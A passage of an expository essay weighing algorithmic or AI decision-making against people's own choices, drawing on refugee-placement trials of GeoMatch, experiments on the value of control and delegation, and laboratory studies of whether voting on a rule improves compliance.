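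But counselors in Structured Choice hardly steered anyone, and generally went along with what people wanted and gave them enough money to pay for it. The experiment therefore compared larger awards and more intensive counseling with smaller awards and less counseling, so it can't show what firm steering would have achieved. It may even support letting people choose for themselves, since the group that did best had about $1,800 more to spend and mostly took courses they had picked.

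The counselors held back because they feared that people pushed into a course would be less committed to it or would give up training altogether, which is the argument from follow-through. They also distrusted their information about the labor market and doubted that they could judge specialized fields. This resembles Hayek's argument, except that the jobseekers may not have known much about wages in those fields either.

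Guided Choice and Maximum Choice make a cleaner comparison because they offered the same amount of money. Counseling was voluntary under Maximum Choice, and only 4 percent of people took part. The prospect of compulsory counseling under Guided Choice seems to have deterred some people, since 59 percent of that group received an account, compared with 66 percent under Maximum Choice. More people trained under Maximum Choice, but that group did not earn more than the Guided Choice group. Participants had already received an average of about five hours of counseling before entering the experiment, so these results don't show that people do equally well with no advice.

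### Placing refugees by algorithm

Governments often decide where refugees will live, and a better placement might help them find work. In 2018, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues proposed a system, now called GeoMatch, that predicts each refugee's chance of employment in every available place. It then recommends placements that maximize expected employment within the quotas. Their simulation for Switzerland suggested that employment in the third year would rise from 15 to 26 percent.

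Simulations of this kind can overestimate the gains. Suppose a refugee would have a 20 percent chance of finding work in any of ten towns, but a model's estimates vary by accident between 15 and 25 percent. The algorithm picks the town with the highest estimate. If the same model is then used to score the choice, the result will show a gain of five percentage points that doesn't exist. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built artificial refugee data in which no placement policy could do better than chance. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of about 60 percent. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees ranged from 22 to 75 percent.

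The GeoMatch team replied with methods that depend less on the model. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), Bansak, Paulson and colleagues used American records to find refugees whom an agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have. Weighting their outcomes to represent the whole group gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8), close to the 13.2 the original model had predicted. With updated data and a different model, the same method gave a gain of 4.3 points, with an interval that again included zero. However, most of the team's estimates were statistically significant, including all those on the original data that grouped the smallest locations together. The records therefore suggest a real gain, but its size is uncertain.

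A live trial has since provided better evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, that Swiss officials placed between 2020 and 2023. Officials saw the algorithm's recommended canton for half of the cases and, for the other half, a canton drawn at random under the same quotas, which approximated the usual procedure. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

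Over three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3 percent of months. The algorithm raised that share by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to 4.3. The effect grew with time. After 36 months, at least one adult was working in 47.7 percent of control-group cases, and the share was 5.2 points higher with the algorithm. For individual adults the gain was 4.6 points, a little under half of what the 2018 simulation had predicted. The Swiss quotas were stricter than those in the simulation, and the early models used pre-pandemic data. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain in months worked was 3.9 points, although the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance.

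The algorithm could succeed only if these refugees made an effort, because living in a canton with suitable jobs doesn't guarantee anyone a job. But officials chose the canton in both groups, so any discouragement at being sent somewhere should have affected the groups about equally. In terms of the formula, the trial changed the benefit of the option but not how it was chosen. It is strong evidence that a better imposed placement produces better results than a worse one. It can't show how either would compare with a canton the refugees had picked, since the Swiss procedure considers their preferences only in narrow cases, such as close family ties.

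The placements also lasted, unlike the pension savings. Only about 5 percent of control cases had a member living outside their assigned canton during the three years. But Swiss law restricts moves between cantons, so staying put doesn't show that a placement suited anyone.

Officials could overrule any recommendation, but they followed 97 percent of them. About half of the recommendations came from a random draw, so officials must have accepted nearly all of the random ones too. They may have had little information on which to base an objection, but a veto used so rarely is a weak check on a bad optimizer. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) found that the system's use in the Netherlands made refugees and reception officers less able to contest decisions, and argues that the authorities should reconsider using it.

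Quotas give an optimizer one advantage that doesn't show up in a single household's budget. If everyone chose the canton with the most jobs, there would not be enough places, so someone has to coordinate the choices. Software can track who has had which share of a scarce resource and arrange turns. As more people follow such a scheme, less may be left for those who decide alone. But people can also coordinate among themselves, as the fishers of Alanya did.

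### Whether the optimizer has the right goal

In all these cases, someone other than the people affected decided what counted as success. The firms wanted workers who stayed, and the Swiss migration authority chose months of employment as the algorithm's target. If the target is wrong, a better optimizer will produce outcomes further from what people want. The canton with the best job prospects may be hours from a refugee's friends, and a worker who leaves a call center after three months may have found something better.

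Even a sensible target like retirement saving depends on a judgment about how much people should care about the future. The economist Choukhmane finds that automatic enrollment improves social welfare if the policymaker is more patient than the savers or gives more weight to people on low incomes. A policymaker who accepted savers' own patience and weighted everyone equally might have no reason to adopt it.

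Defenders of optimizers can answer that people's own choices serve the wrong goals too. A smoker may buy cigarettes because of a craving he wishes he didn't have, and a bank that blocked the sale would follow his considered wishes more closely than his own choice does. Designers can also improve an optimizer's target. Some of the GeoMatch researchers have worked on ways to combine predicted employment with refugees' own preferences, and a choice engine can ask people what matters to them, though it may misinterpret the answers.

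This reply is strongest where nearly everyone shares the goal, as with the antifreeze, and weaker where people want different things. Some smokers know the risks and would accept a shorter life. Conly can say that they don't fully appreciate what they are giving up, and sometimes that will be true. But if every refusal counts as a failure to appreciate the facts, no refusal could show that the optimizer had the wrong goal.

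Letting people opt out at least produces some evidence about whether a default suits them. When 57 percent of employees turn down an automatic increase in their pension contributions, some are probably being shortsighted, and others may have no money to spare. An employer could ask them why and set the next default accordingly. If the increase had been compulsory, nobody could have refused it, and the employer would have had less reason to ask.

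## The case that choosing has value in itself

Suppose a bank, without asking, imposes exactly the budget a couple would have written for themselves, and they keep to it as well as they would have kept to their own. Many people would still think the couple had lost something. If they are right, the formula for the value of a plan omits the value of choosing it, and better prediction can't make up for that omission.

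### A good life and a right to decide

One version of this view is that making choices is part of living well, as friendship is. Mill called individuality an element of well-being. He thought a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even when some other way would be better in itself. On this version, the couple have missed something good.

The other version is that people have a right to decide their own affairs. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient, even if the operation succeeds and the patient would have agreed to it. The bank wrongs the couple in the same way, whether or not they would have benefited from writing a budget themselves.

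The two versions differ on trade-offs and delegation. If choosing is one good among others, a large enough gain in savings or health can make up for losing it. Conly could accept that much, since she already counts the psychological burden of a ban as a drawback. If choosing is a right, it is meant to rule out such trade-offs, at least when the gain is moderate. As for delegation, a couple who knowingly hand their budget to a planner give up some of the good of choosing, perhaps sensibly, but nobody has violated their right, because the decision was theirs to hand over.

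Both versions have difficulties. Anyone who thinks choosing is part of a good life has to say which choices count, since choosing among forty toothpastes improves few lives. Anyone who relies on a right to choose has to explain why it is acceptable to stop a friend who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. A common answer is that the friend never decided to drink antifreeze, but that answer doesn't extend to smokers who know what is in a cigarette.

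### Procedural utility

Economists usually judge a decision by its outcome. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) argued in *Introducing Procedural Utility* that people also care how the outcome comes about, and that economic theory should take this into account. Procedural utility is the well-being people get from the process, apart from the outcome itself.

Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, distinguished three reasons people may care about a process apart from its outcome. They may value an institution, such as a rule about who decides how to share money out. They may like or dislike the activity itself, as some people enjoy planning and others hate it. And they may care how others treat them, which overlaps with the relational model of fair procedures.

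The value of choosing is hard to measure separately because changing the procedure usually changes the result too. To separate the two, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreigners in the same cantons, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them. Life satisfaction was higher in cantons with stronger rights to vote on policy, and the link was stronger for citizens than for foreigners. Part of that difference could still come from results, if voters choose policies that favor themselves.

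According to *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, Benz and Frey found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their jobs than employees with similar earnings and workloads, and attributed this to greater freedom to decide. Selection may explain some of the gap, because people who dislike taking orders are more likely to start a business and might be unhappy as employees.

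Procedural utility would add a term to the formula:

value = (benefit if fully carried out × share carried out) − cost of deciding + value of having decided

How much the value of choosing matters depends on how far apart the plans' results are. In the invented household example, if a machine carried out either plan in full, the optimizer's plan yielded 100 and the couple's own yielded 77, so having decided for themselves would need to be worth more than 23 to make the couple's plan better. If the optimizer copies the couple's own budget, as the bank did, the result is 56 against 53, and having decided would need to be worth only more than 3. This calculation applies only to the version in which choosing is a good, because a right isn't a quantity that can be added to a total.

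### What people pay to keep control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to measure how much people value making a decision themselves. In each pair of participants, the principal could choose a project for both of them or let the agent choose it. Whoever chose the project also chose how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal had to state the least effort the agent would have to make for handing over the decision to be worthwhile. At that level, the principal should have found keeping the decision and handing it over equally attractive.

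Bartling and colleagues then turned the two situations into ordinary lotteries with the same chances and payoffs, and asked the principal what each lottery was worth. Someone who cared only about money would have valued both equally. Most principals put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing over the decision, so they had required extra money to give up control. If a principal valued that lottery at 110 and the one that matched keeping control at 100, making the decision was worth 10 to that person. Since the same person valued both lotteries, a general dislike of risk can't easily explain the gap.

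In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) showed participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, a series of quiz questions for 15 seconds each. Participants estimated the chance that they would answer each question correctly or, for questions on a partner's quiz, that the partner would. They then made a series of bets. In each, a participant chose between winning $20 if she later answered one of her own questions correctly and winning $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. She saw her two estimates again as she chose, so overconfidence couldn't explain choosing the bet she had rated less likely to win.

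Participants bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time, compared with the 56.4 percent expected if they had wanted only to maximize their expected winnings. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets. In the working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) put the average premium for betting on oneself at $0.62 to $1.19. With a $20 prize, a participant willing to give up that much would bet on themselves even if their partner seemed 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to be right.

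The premium varied a good deal around the average. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero. A little over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would rather have relied on their partner.

As a rough illustration, suppose the couple valued control at 8 to 15 percent of what was at stake. If the optimizer copied their own budget, control would be worth about 4.5 to 8.4, more than the gap of 3. If a machine carried out a better plan in full, control would be worth at most 15, less than the gap of 23. People may care far more about running their household than about a quiz, or they may care less.

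Participants in the quiz may also have been paying for self-reliance rather than for a right to decide. They made a free choice whichever way they bet, but betting on themselves made the result depend on their own knowledge. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate self-reliance from a desire for power and a desire for independence from other people. It concludes that self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country.

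That finding matters for AI because a machine's decision frustrates a wish to rely on oneself as much as a banker's does. If people mainly disliked being subject to someone else's will, they might mind the machine's decision less. But a little control may be enough to satisfy the wish for self-reliance. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites experiments in which people turned down an algorithm that predicted far better than they did, unless they could make a small change to its answer. If the same is true of budgets, a couple who adjust one of ChatGPT's figures might get much of what they value about choosing while keeping most of its plan. A company could also try to satisfy them by letting them adjust a figure that makes no difference.

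### When people would rather not choose

In these experiments, choosing took little thought. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, varied how much thinking it took to keep control. Participants faced 16 investment problems, such as whether to take a certain $2 or a coin toss that paid either $5 or $1. For each problem, they could pay 25 cents to have their own choice count, or accept for free whatever a person called Pat had chosen. Participants knew that Pat usually made the most common choice, but never saw what that choice was.

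| Group | What keeping control involved | Share of choices handed to Pat |
|---|---|---|
| Prior choice | Reusing a choice already made | 31% |
| Experienced, new choice | Choosing again in a problem already considered | 46% |
| New choice | Considering the problem for the first time | 55% |

The fee and the information about Pat were the same for all 674 people in the analysis, so the difference came from having to consider the decision. The middle group's result is the most surprising, because these people had already worked through the problems. It made little difference whether Dykstra and colleagues reminded them of their earlier choices. Saving time doesn't seem to explain the result either, since this group spent about as long on the study as the people who could reuse their choices.

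In a further experiment, everyone faced the problems for the first time, but some had to say what they would choose even if they handed the decision over. These participants couldn't avoid the thinking by giving up control, and they gave it up 43 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others.

Participants were glad to have someone else do the work of choosing, but they still wanted a sensible result. They were 17 percentage points less likely to hand over a decision when they heard that Pat made unusual choices, and they also gave up control less often when a random draw would decide for them.

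The experiment provides less evidence about whether choosing is valuable in itself. People who could reuse an earlier choice paid the fee 69 percent of the time, but many of them may have paid because they preferred their own investment to Pat's. Dykstra and colleagues measured how much the burden of deciding can outweigh both the value of control and the value of the option. Unlike Owens and colleagues, they did not set out to separate the two.

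An optimizer would have difficulty guessing who wants to be spared that burden. Dykstra and colleagues asked other people to predict the results, and these predictors expected women to give up control 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men. The actual difference was 5 points in the new-choice group and zero in the prior-choice group. The predictors also wrongly expected people without college degrees to be more willing than graduates to give up control. Only age made a consistent difference, with people under 33 handing over more decisions.

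Some decisions are painful as well as tiring. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) compared American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents had made the decision, while in France the doctors usually had. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt. The two countries differ in many other ways, but in laboratory studies using imagined cases, people who pictured making the decision themselves also felt worse than people who pictured a doctor making it. But feeling worse did not make them more willing to give the decision up.

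That combination is awkward for both sides. If procedural utility is well-being, it was negative for these parents, and a doctor who decided for them would have spared them suffering. But people can want to make a decision even when they know that making it will hurt. A parent may think the decision belongs to the family alone, which is much closer to claiming a right than to enjoying a choice.

### What people would hand to an AI agent

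An AI agent can take over both the thinking and the work, so it offers more relief than Pat did. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey had 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area.

People wanted the system to do the entire task in 15 percent of cases, none of it in 16 percent, and part of it in the rest. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People disagreed more about personal finance than about most other areas. They wanted to hand over the whole task in about 17 percent of answers and none of it in about 19 percent.

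Some respondents worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did a task for them, which is close to the idea that choosing and doing are part of a good life. Those who worried more wanted only slightly less automation. After adjusting for other factors, a one-point increase in this worry was associated with a 0.08-point decrease in desire for automation, while a one-point increase in trust in the agent was associated with a 0.47-point increase. People also wanted more automation of tasks for which they had already used AI or expected to save money.

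Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some AI involvement to describe it in their own words. They report a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". About a quarter of the usable answers combined asking for help with asking the agent to act, but only 8.8 percent explicitly mentioned keeping approval, review or the final decision. Others may have assumed they would have a veto, or may not have thought about it.

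These tasks were also hypothetical, and 88 percent of respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports experiments, one using real money, that made people weigh control against results. In each experiment, about 210 people compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each option either let them approve the decision or gave them no influence over it, and promised either a better or a worse result.

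When participants imagined investing part of their income, differences in the algorithm's promised return explained about 26 percent of the variation in their preferences, while whether it gave them the final say explained about 1 percent. When they had a real £1 to invest, having the final say had no detectable effect. In dating, control over whether to accept a match explained more of the variation (13 to 15 percent) than the accuracy of the match did (8 to 10 percent).

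The contrast between money and romance is plausible, but part of it may come from the size of the rewards. The better investment offered a return of 21 percent and the worse one 3 percent, a gap few investors would ignore. The better dating service was 95 percent accurate and the worse one 75 percent. Control might have mattered more if the gap in returns had been smaller or the stake larger than £1. "Control" here also meant only a veto over somebody else's proposal, so the experiments can't show how much people would give up to draw up the options themselves.

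### What handing over a choice shows

People hand over a choice when making it themselves is worth less to them than the trouble it takes plus any gain they expect from a better decision. They may still value choosing, just as a parent who hires a babysitter may value time with the children but value an evening out more on that occasion. The share of choices that people gave to Pat rose from 31 to 55 percent when choosing became more work, but they may have valued choosing as much as before.

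People's willingness to hand over a choice also depends on when someone asks them. Dykstra and colleagues advise that managers and policymakers who want people to accept others' choices should step in before those people have considered what they would do themselves. A company could follow that advice by offering to take over a customer's budget before showing any spending figures. If many customers agreed, the company could then report that people don't much want to choose, even though the same customers might have refused an hour later.

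For those who believe in a right to decide, high rates of delegation are no objection, because people can value a right they rarely use. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* recounts Güth and Weck-Hannemann's finding that most voters treated their voting rights as beyond price, though a single vote hardly ever affects an election. Many of the people who let Pat invest for them would presumably have objected if the researchers had assigned Pat to them without their consent, even though the investment would have been the same.

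The evidence counts more strongly against the idea that choosing is part of a good life. If that were equally true of every choice, people would give up something important each time they let an agent book a flight, and most don't seem to think they do. A defender can reply that only some choices are part of a good life, such as those about love, work or how to raise a child. The dating experiment and the low figures for emotional support fit that reply. But the reply would be hard to defend if people who had used reliable agents for years handed over those choices as readily as they hand over flight bookings, and didn't regret it.

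Neither side can treat people's preferences as evidence only when they support its view. Conly could call the control premium one more mistake that costs people money, but people who misjudge their own interests may also misjudge what they lose by delegating, so their eagerness to hand over decisions proves little. Likewise, someone who cites the premium as evidence that choosing is valuable can't dismiss as lazy the participants who gave their choices to Pat.

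These experiments tested one decision at a time, so none of them could detect a loss that accumulates over many decisions. A couple might sensibly let an agent plan their meals, then their holidays, then their savings and the children's activities, since each handover could save more trouble than the choice was worth. After ten years, they might have a well-run life in which they had decided very little, without ever being asked whether they wanted that.

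## Does choosing change how people act afterwards?

People who favor deciding with others and people who favor a good optimizer disagree first about the process effect, which is whether people follow a plan better because they chose it. For example, a couple might keep to a budget better if they chose it than if a bank imposed the same one.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that choosing changes how people act afterwards. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites research finding that farmers in southern India are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But farmers who manage to write rules together may have been unusually cooperative to begin with. Randomly assigning people to groups in a laboratory doesn't remove this problem, because groups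 that vote for a rule will still contain more people who like it than groups that reject it.

### A vote that a computer could override

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman solved the problem by letting everyone vote and then ignoring some of the votes at random. They put 276 students at Brown University into anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a computer paired each student with someone from the same group to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows what a player earned, in points worth two cents each.

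| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect | 60 | 40 |

Cooperation fell from 32 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the tenth. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while the partner cooperated, which would cut that player's 60 points to 48. With the fine in place, cooperating pays 2 points more than defecting against a partner who cooperates, but it still costs 30 points against a partner who defects. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating pays only when

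2 × p > 30 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 94 percent. The fine therefore gives people a reason to cooperate only if they are nearly sure that others will respond to it too.

About 53 percent of the students voted for the fine. In each group, the computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke ties. If it didn't, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it. They then played ten more rounds. The next table gives the share of students in groups with the fine who cooperated in the first of those rounds.

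| How the student had voted | The group voted the fine in | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row contains a selection effect. Supporters of the fine made up 76 percent of the students in groups that voted it in, but only 52 percent where the computer imposed it, and supporters cooperated more in both cases. The other two rows remove that effect by comparing people who voted the same way. Whether a supporter's group chose the fine or had it imposed depended on other people's votes and on the computer, not on the supporter's character. This assumes that votes within a group were unrelated, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that they were related.

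Choosing the fine raised cooperation among supporters by 24 percentage points but at first made no difference among opponents. Voting changed how well the fine worked, but it did not make people more cooperative in general. In groups without the fine, supporters cooperated 24 percent of the time whether the group or the computer had decided. Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed about two thirds of that gap to the fine itself, about a quarter to having chosen it, and less than a tenth to selection.

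The estimate for supporters is imprecise because it comes from 55 students who chose the fine and 33 who had it imposed. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared only groups whose votes had tied, cooperation over the last ten rounds was 52 percent where the fine won and 44 percent where the computer imposed it. There were just 11 such groups, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect among supporters also came almost entirely from students with lower math scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. They cooperated 86 percent of the time under a chosen fine and 38 percent under an imposed one, while higher scorers cooperated about 77 percent of the time in either case.

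### Good news about the neighbors

A student who sees the fine pass also learns that at least two of the four group members wanted it, and may cooperate because those members seem likely to cooperate too. An optimizer could produce the same effect without giving anyone a vote, by publishing a poll.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 with 148 more students. The computer almost always ignored the votes, but each group learned whether at least two or at most two of its members had voted for the fine. Supporters who had the fine imposed on them, and knew that at least two members wanted it, cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent among supporters whose groups had chosen it. The researchers concluded that information could account for only about a fifth of the effect. But they were comparing sessions held nearly three years apart, so the two sets of students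 might have differed, although they had cooperated at almost the same rate before voting.

The psychologists' theory of autonomous motivation would explain the remainder by the fact that people who chose the fine have adopted its purpose as their own. Another explanation is that the vote helps people coordinate. It is public, so everyone who sees the fine pass may take it as a signal to start cooperating together. Coordination would matter a great deal in a game where cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 94 percent sure that the partner will cooperate too.

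### A task in which nobody depends on anyone else

A later experiment, *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019), helps to separate ownership from coordination. It proposes a method that doesn't require people under an imposed rule to vote. This avoids a weakness in the earlier design, where some of the gap might have come from annoyance at having a vote ignored rather than from any benefit of choosing.

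The method corrects for the surplus of supporters in groups that pass a rule. In the 2010 data, including the extra sessions, supporters in groups that chose the fine cooperated 80 percent of the time and opponents 40 percent. Supporters made up 75 percent of those groups, so the average was 70 percent. But they made up only about 53 percent of all voters, and with that weight the average drops:

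0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40 = 61 percent

Where the computer imposed the fine, 48 percent cooperated. About 9 points of the raw 22-point gap therefore came from selection, and the remaining 13 points were the effect of choosing (p = 0.04). The method fails when people in the same group resemble each other. In simulations with no true effect, this resemblance raised the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 15 percent. People in couples and villages often resemble each other, so using the method on them without further adjustment would be risky.

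Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei then applied it to a new task. They gave 216 students at the University of York 20 minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. Students could use the internet if they got bored. Everyone first worked for a flat £8. In the second part, groups of three received either the same flat payment or 25 pence for each correct answer. Some groups voted on the payment scheme, and the computer assigned one to the others. Under both schemes, a student's pay didn't depend on how hard anyone else worked.

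Students who had the piece rate imposed on them averaged 41.0 correct answers, and those whose group had voted for it averaged 47.8. Nearly half of that gap came from selection, because people who are good at sums tend to vote for piece rates. After weighting to correct for this, the gap was 3.5 answers, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Under the flat payment, groups that had voted did slightly worse than groups that had not, but that difference could also be due to chance.

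This contrast is better explained by coordination than by ownership. If people worked harder simply because they had chosen the rules, they should have done so when adding numbers. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that choosing may matter only when the best action depends on what others will do, because a vote then changes what people expect each other to do. They point out that another experiment, in which pay depended partly on co-workers' results, did find an effect on effort.

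But the York result is weaker evidence against ownership than it first appears. An increase of 3.5 answers would be 9 percent more output, which most employers would welcome, and the margin of error runs from a small loss to a gain of about 22 percent. Students with an imposed piece rate were also working almost the whole time, trying much harder than most people on a household budget, so extra motivation had little room to raise their output. They spent an average of 7 seconds browsing the internet, compared with 458 seconds for those on the flat payment.

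If coordination is the main mechanism, the effect should be larger for a couple than for a person living alone, who has nobody to coordinate with. A partner who skips a restaurant meal to save money loses out if the other partner spends the savings, so each has to trust the other to keep to the plan.

### When the vote makes no difference

Results from other laboratories are mixed. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) lists 24 papers in which people cooperated more under rules or leaders chosen by vote, and 16 in which the effect was mixed, absent or negative for at least some participants. Markussen and Tyran conclude that the benefit is not firmly established in cooperation games. The count is a crude guide, because many of the positive experiments didn't separate the effect of choosing from selection.

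*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier 2017) did separate them and found almost no effect on average. Students in Mannheim played in groups of three, and each received 20 points. Every point a student put into a common pot gave each member half a point, so the group gained from contributions but each student did better by keeping the points. The groups voted on a rule that fined anyone who contributed less than the full 20. The fine was only 4 points, while contributing all 20 left a student 10 points worse off, so a selfish student would ignore the rule. As in the Brown experiment, a computer overrode some votes.

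Students contributed 16.1 points when their group had adopted the rule and 7.9 when their group had rejected it. After Gallier allowed for the rule itself, selection and what people learned from the vote's result, the vote accounted for only about 1 point of the 8-point difference, and that could have been chance. Supporters gave slightly less under a chosen rule (16.4) than under an imposed one that they knew most of the group wanted (16.9). Their contributions were already close to the maximum, so a vote could not have raised them much.

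The effect appeared among opponents instead. Those whose group outvoted them contributed 14.7 points, while opponents contributed only 2 when the computer imposed the rule and told them that most of their group supported it. Gallier interprets this to mean that people will follow a rule they dislike if a majority properly adopted it. That would matter a great deal for decisions that bind people with different aims, but the lower figure comes from four students. It also reverses the pattern at Brown, where supporters responded to the vote and opponents at first did not. Markussen and Tyran describe Gallier's result the other way round, with supporters complying more and outvoted opponents less, which doesn't match the figures in Gallier's paper. We therefore can't safely assume that a vote wins over the losers or that it alienates them.

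Group size and culture may explain some of the disagreement. In an experiment that Markussen and Tyran describe, voting raised cooperation much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, probably because one person's vote reveals less about a large group. In another experiment, a vote increased contributions only when people could also make non-binding promises to each other.

The most striking exception comes from China. In a Swiss experiment, a mild fine worked much better when people had voted for it. Researchers repeated the experiment in China and found that people cooperated more when the experimenters imposed the fine. Markussen and Tyran think this suggests that voting adds authority to a rule mainly where people expect to have a vote. But they also cite positive results from Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt, so the effect isn't confined to rich Western democracies. Nobody has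 yet worked out which parts of a culture matter.

The Ugandan experiment is relevant to delegation because its participants chose a person rather than a rule. Group leaders could punish people who didn't contribute, and groups cooperated more under leaders they had elected than under leaders picked at random. People may therefore get some of the benefit of choosing by choosing who decides. However, voters may also have elected better leaders, and a comparison with random appointment can't separate that effect from the effect of choosing.

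### How long the effect lasts

At Brown, the estimated benefit of having chosen the fine stayed between 20 and 32 points among supporters in all ten rounds after the vote, with no clear sign of fading. Opponents began to cooperate more after two or three rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but most of that gain had disappeared by the end. A session took little more than half an hour, so these results don't show whether a couple would still feel bound by a vote three months later.

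An elected authority can also undo the benefit of choosing. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, mention an experiment in which groups that chose who would punish defectors cooperated more at first. But the chosen enforcers were more lenient than the assigned ones, and after repeated play the groups with assigned enforcers cooperated more.

Langenbach and Tausch studied what happens when people inherit a rule. They had 300 participants in Bonn play a game like Gallier's, with the same mild fine. In the first generation, some groups voted on the fine, and a computer decided for the others. Each second-generation group then played under whatever rule its predecessor had ended up with, knowing how the rule had come about but not how the earlier group had behaved.

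| Situation | First generation's contribution | Second generation's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine adopted by vote | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| Fine imposed at random | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Fine rejected by vote | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| No fine, decided at random | 8.1 | 7.9 |

In the first generation, contributions were about 4 points higher after a vote for the fine, though part of that gap was due to selection. By the second generation, the advantage had practically disappeared (p = 0.85). But people contributed less when they knew their predecessors had voted against the fine than when they knew a computer had decided against it, although the published version of *Inherited Institutions* calls this difference marginal.

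The second generation were strangers to the first, whereas children or new colleagues who know the people who made a rule might feel more attached to it. Still, the result fits the idea that the benefit is limited to those who took part. For them, the benefit can extend to other situations. Langenbach and Tausch cite evidence that people who have successfully voted for a rule in one group also cooperate more in a second group where they had no say.

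### Choices that people make alone

Many decisions an optimizer might take over, such as how much to exercise or what to study, mainly affect one person. Coordination can't explain an effect of choosing in these cases, so research on individual choice is a better test of whether ownership matters.

In *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (2008), the psychologists Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined dozens of experiments in which some people had a choice and others did not. Choice increased people's interest in the task, effort, performance and sense of competence. The effect was larger for children than for adults, and larger when nobody offered a reward afterwards.

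In many of these experiments, each person without a choice received whatever option another participant had picked. This keeps the options the same across the two groups, but the choosers are still more likely to get something they like, so some of the benefit may come from better fit. Patall and colleagues found that choice had its largest effect when it was irrelevant to the task, such as which color of pen to use. Fit can hardly matter much in those cases, so choosing itself probably has some effect. They also found a larger effect when the people without a choice were under the most pressure, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of choosing is really harm from being pressured.

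Later work suggests that the published effects may be too large. Researchers have long reported that people learn physical skills better if they decide when to receive feedback. McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analytic Findings in the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature*, found that this apparent benefit shrank to little or nothing once they accounted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This doesn't refute Patall and colleagues, who covered many other tasks, but small experiments with inflated results could have raised their averages too.

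People are sometimes more motivated when someone else chooses for them. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), the psychologists Iyengar and Lepper gave word puzzles to children in the San Francisco area. Some children picked the kind of puzzle, some had an experimenter pick it, and some were told that their mothers had picked it. European American children solved the most puzzles, and later kept playing the longest, when they had chosen for themselves. Asian American children did best when they believed that their mothers had chosen. In a second experiment, Asian American children played a computer game that taught arithmetic, and they did better when their classmates had made trivial choices about the game than when they had made those choices themselves. Both groups did poorly when an outsider chose.

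For these children, having someone else choose did harm only when that person was a stranger. This fits the theory of autonomous motivation, which doesn't require people to decide alone. If people trusted an optimizer enough, they might follow through on its choices as the children did on their mothers', but these experiments don't show that people would trust a bank or a piece of software that much.

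### Step goals and health

Trials of health programs measure the most relevant kind of follow-through, because people have to keep up the behavior for months. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis et al., 2021) combined trials of programs based on self-determination theory and found small to medium improvements in health behavior, some of which remained at later follow-ups. Behavior improved more where autonomous motivation had increased more, as the theory predicts. But these programs usually combine choice with sympathetic counseling and an explanation of why the behavior matters, so the trials can't show how much the choice contributed.

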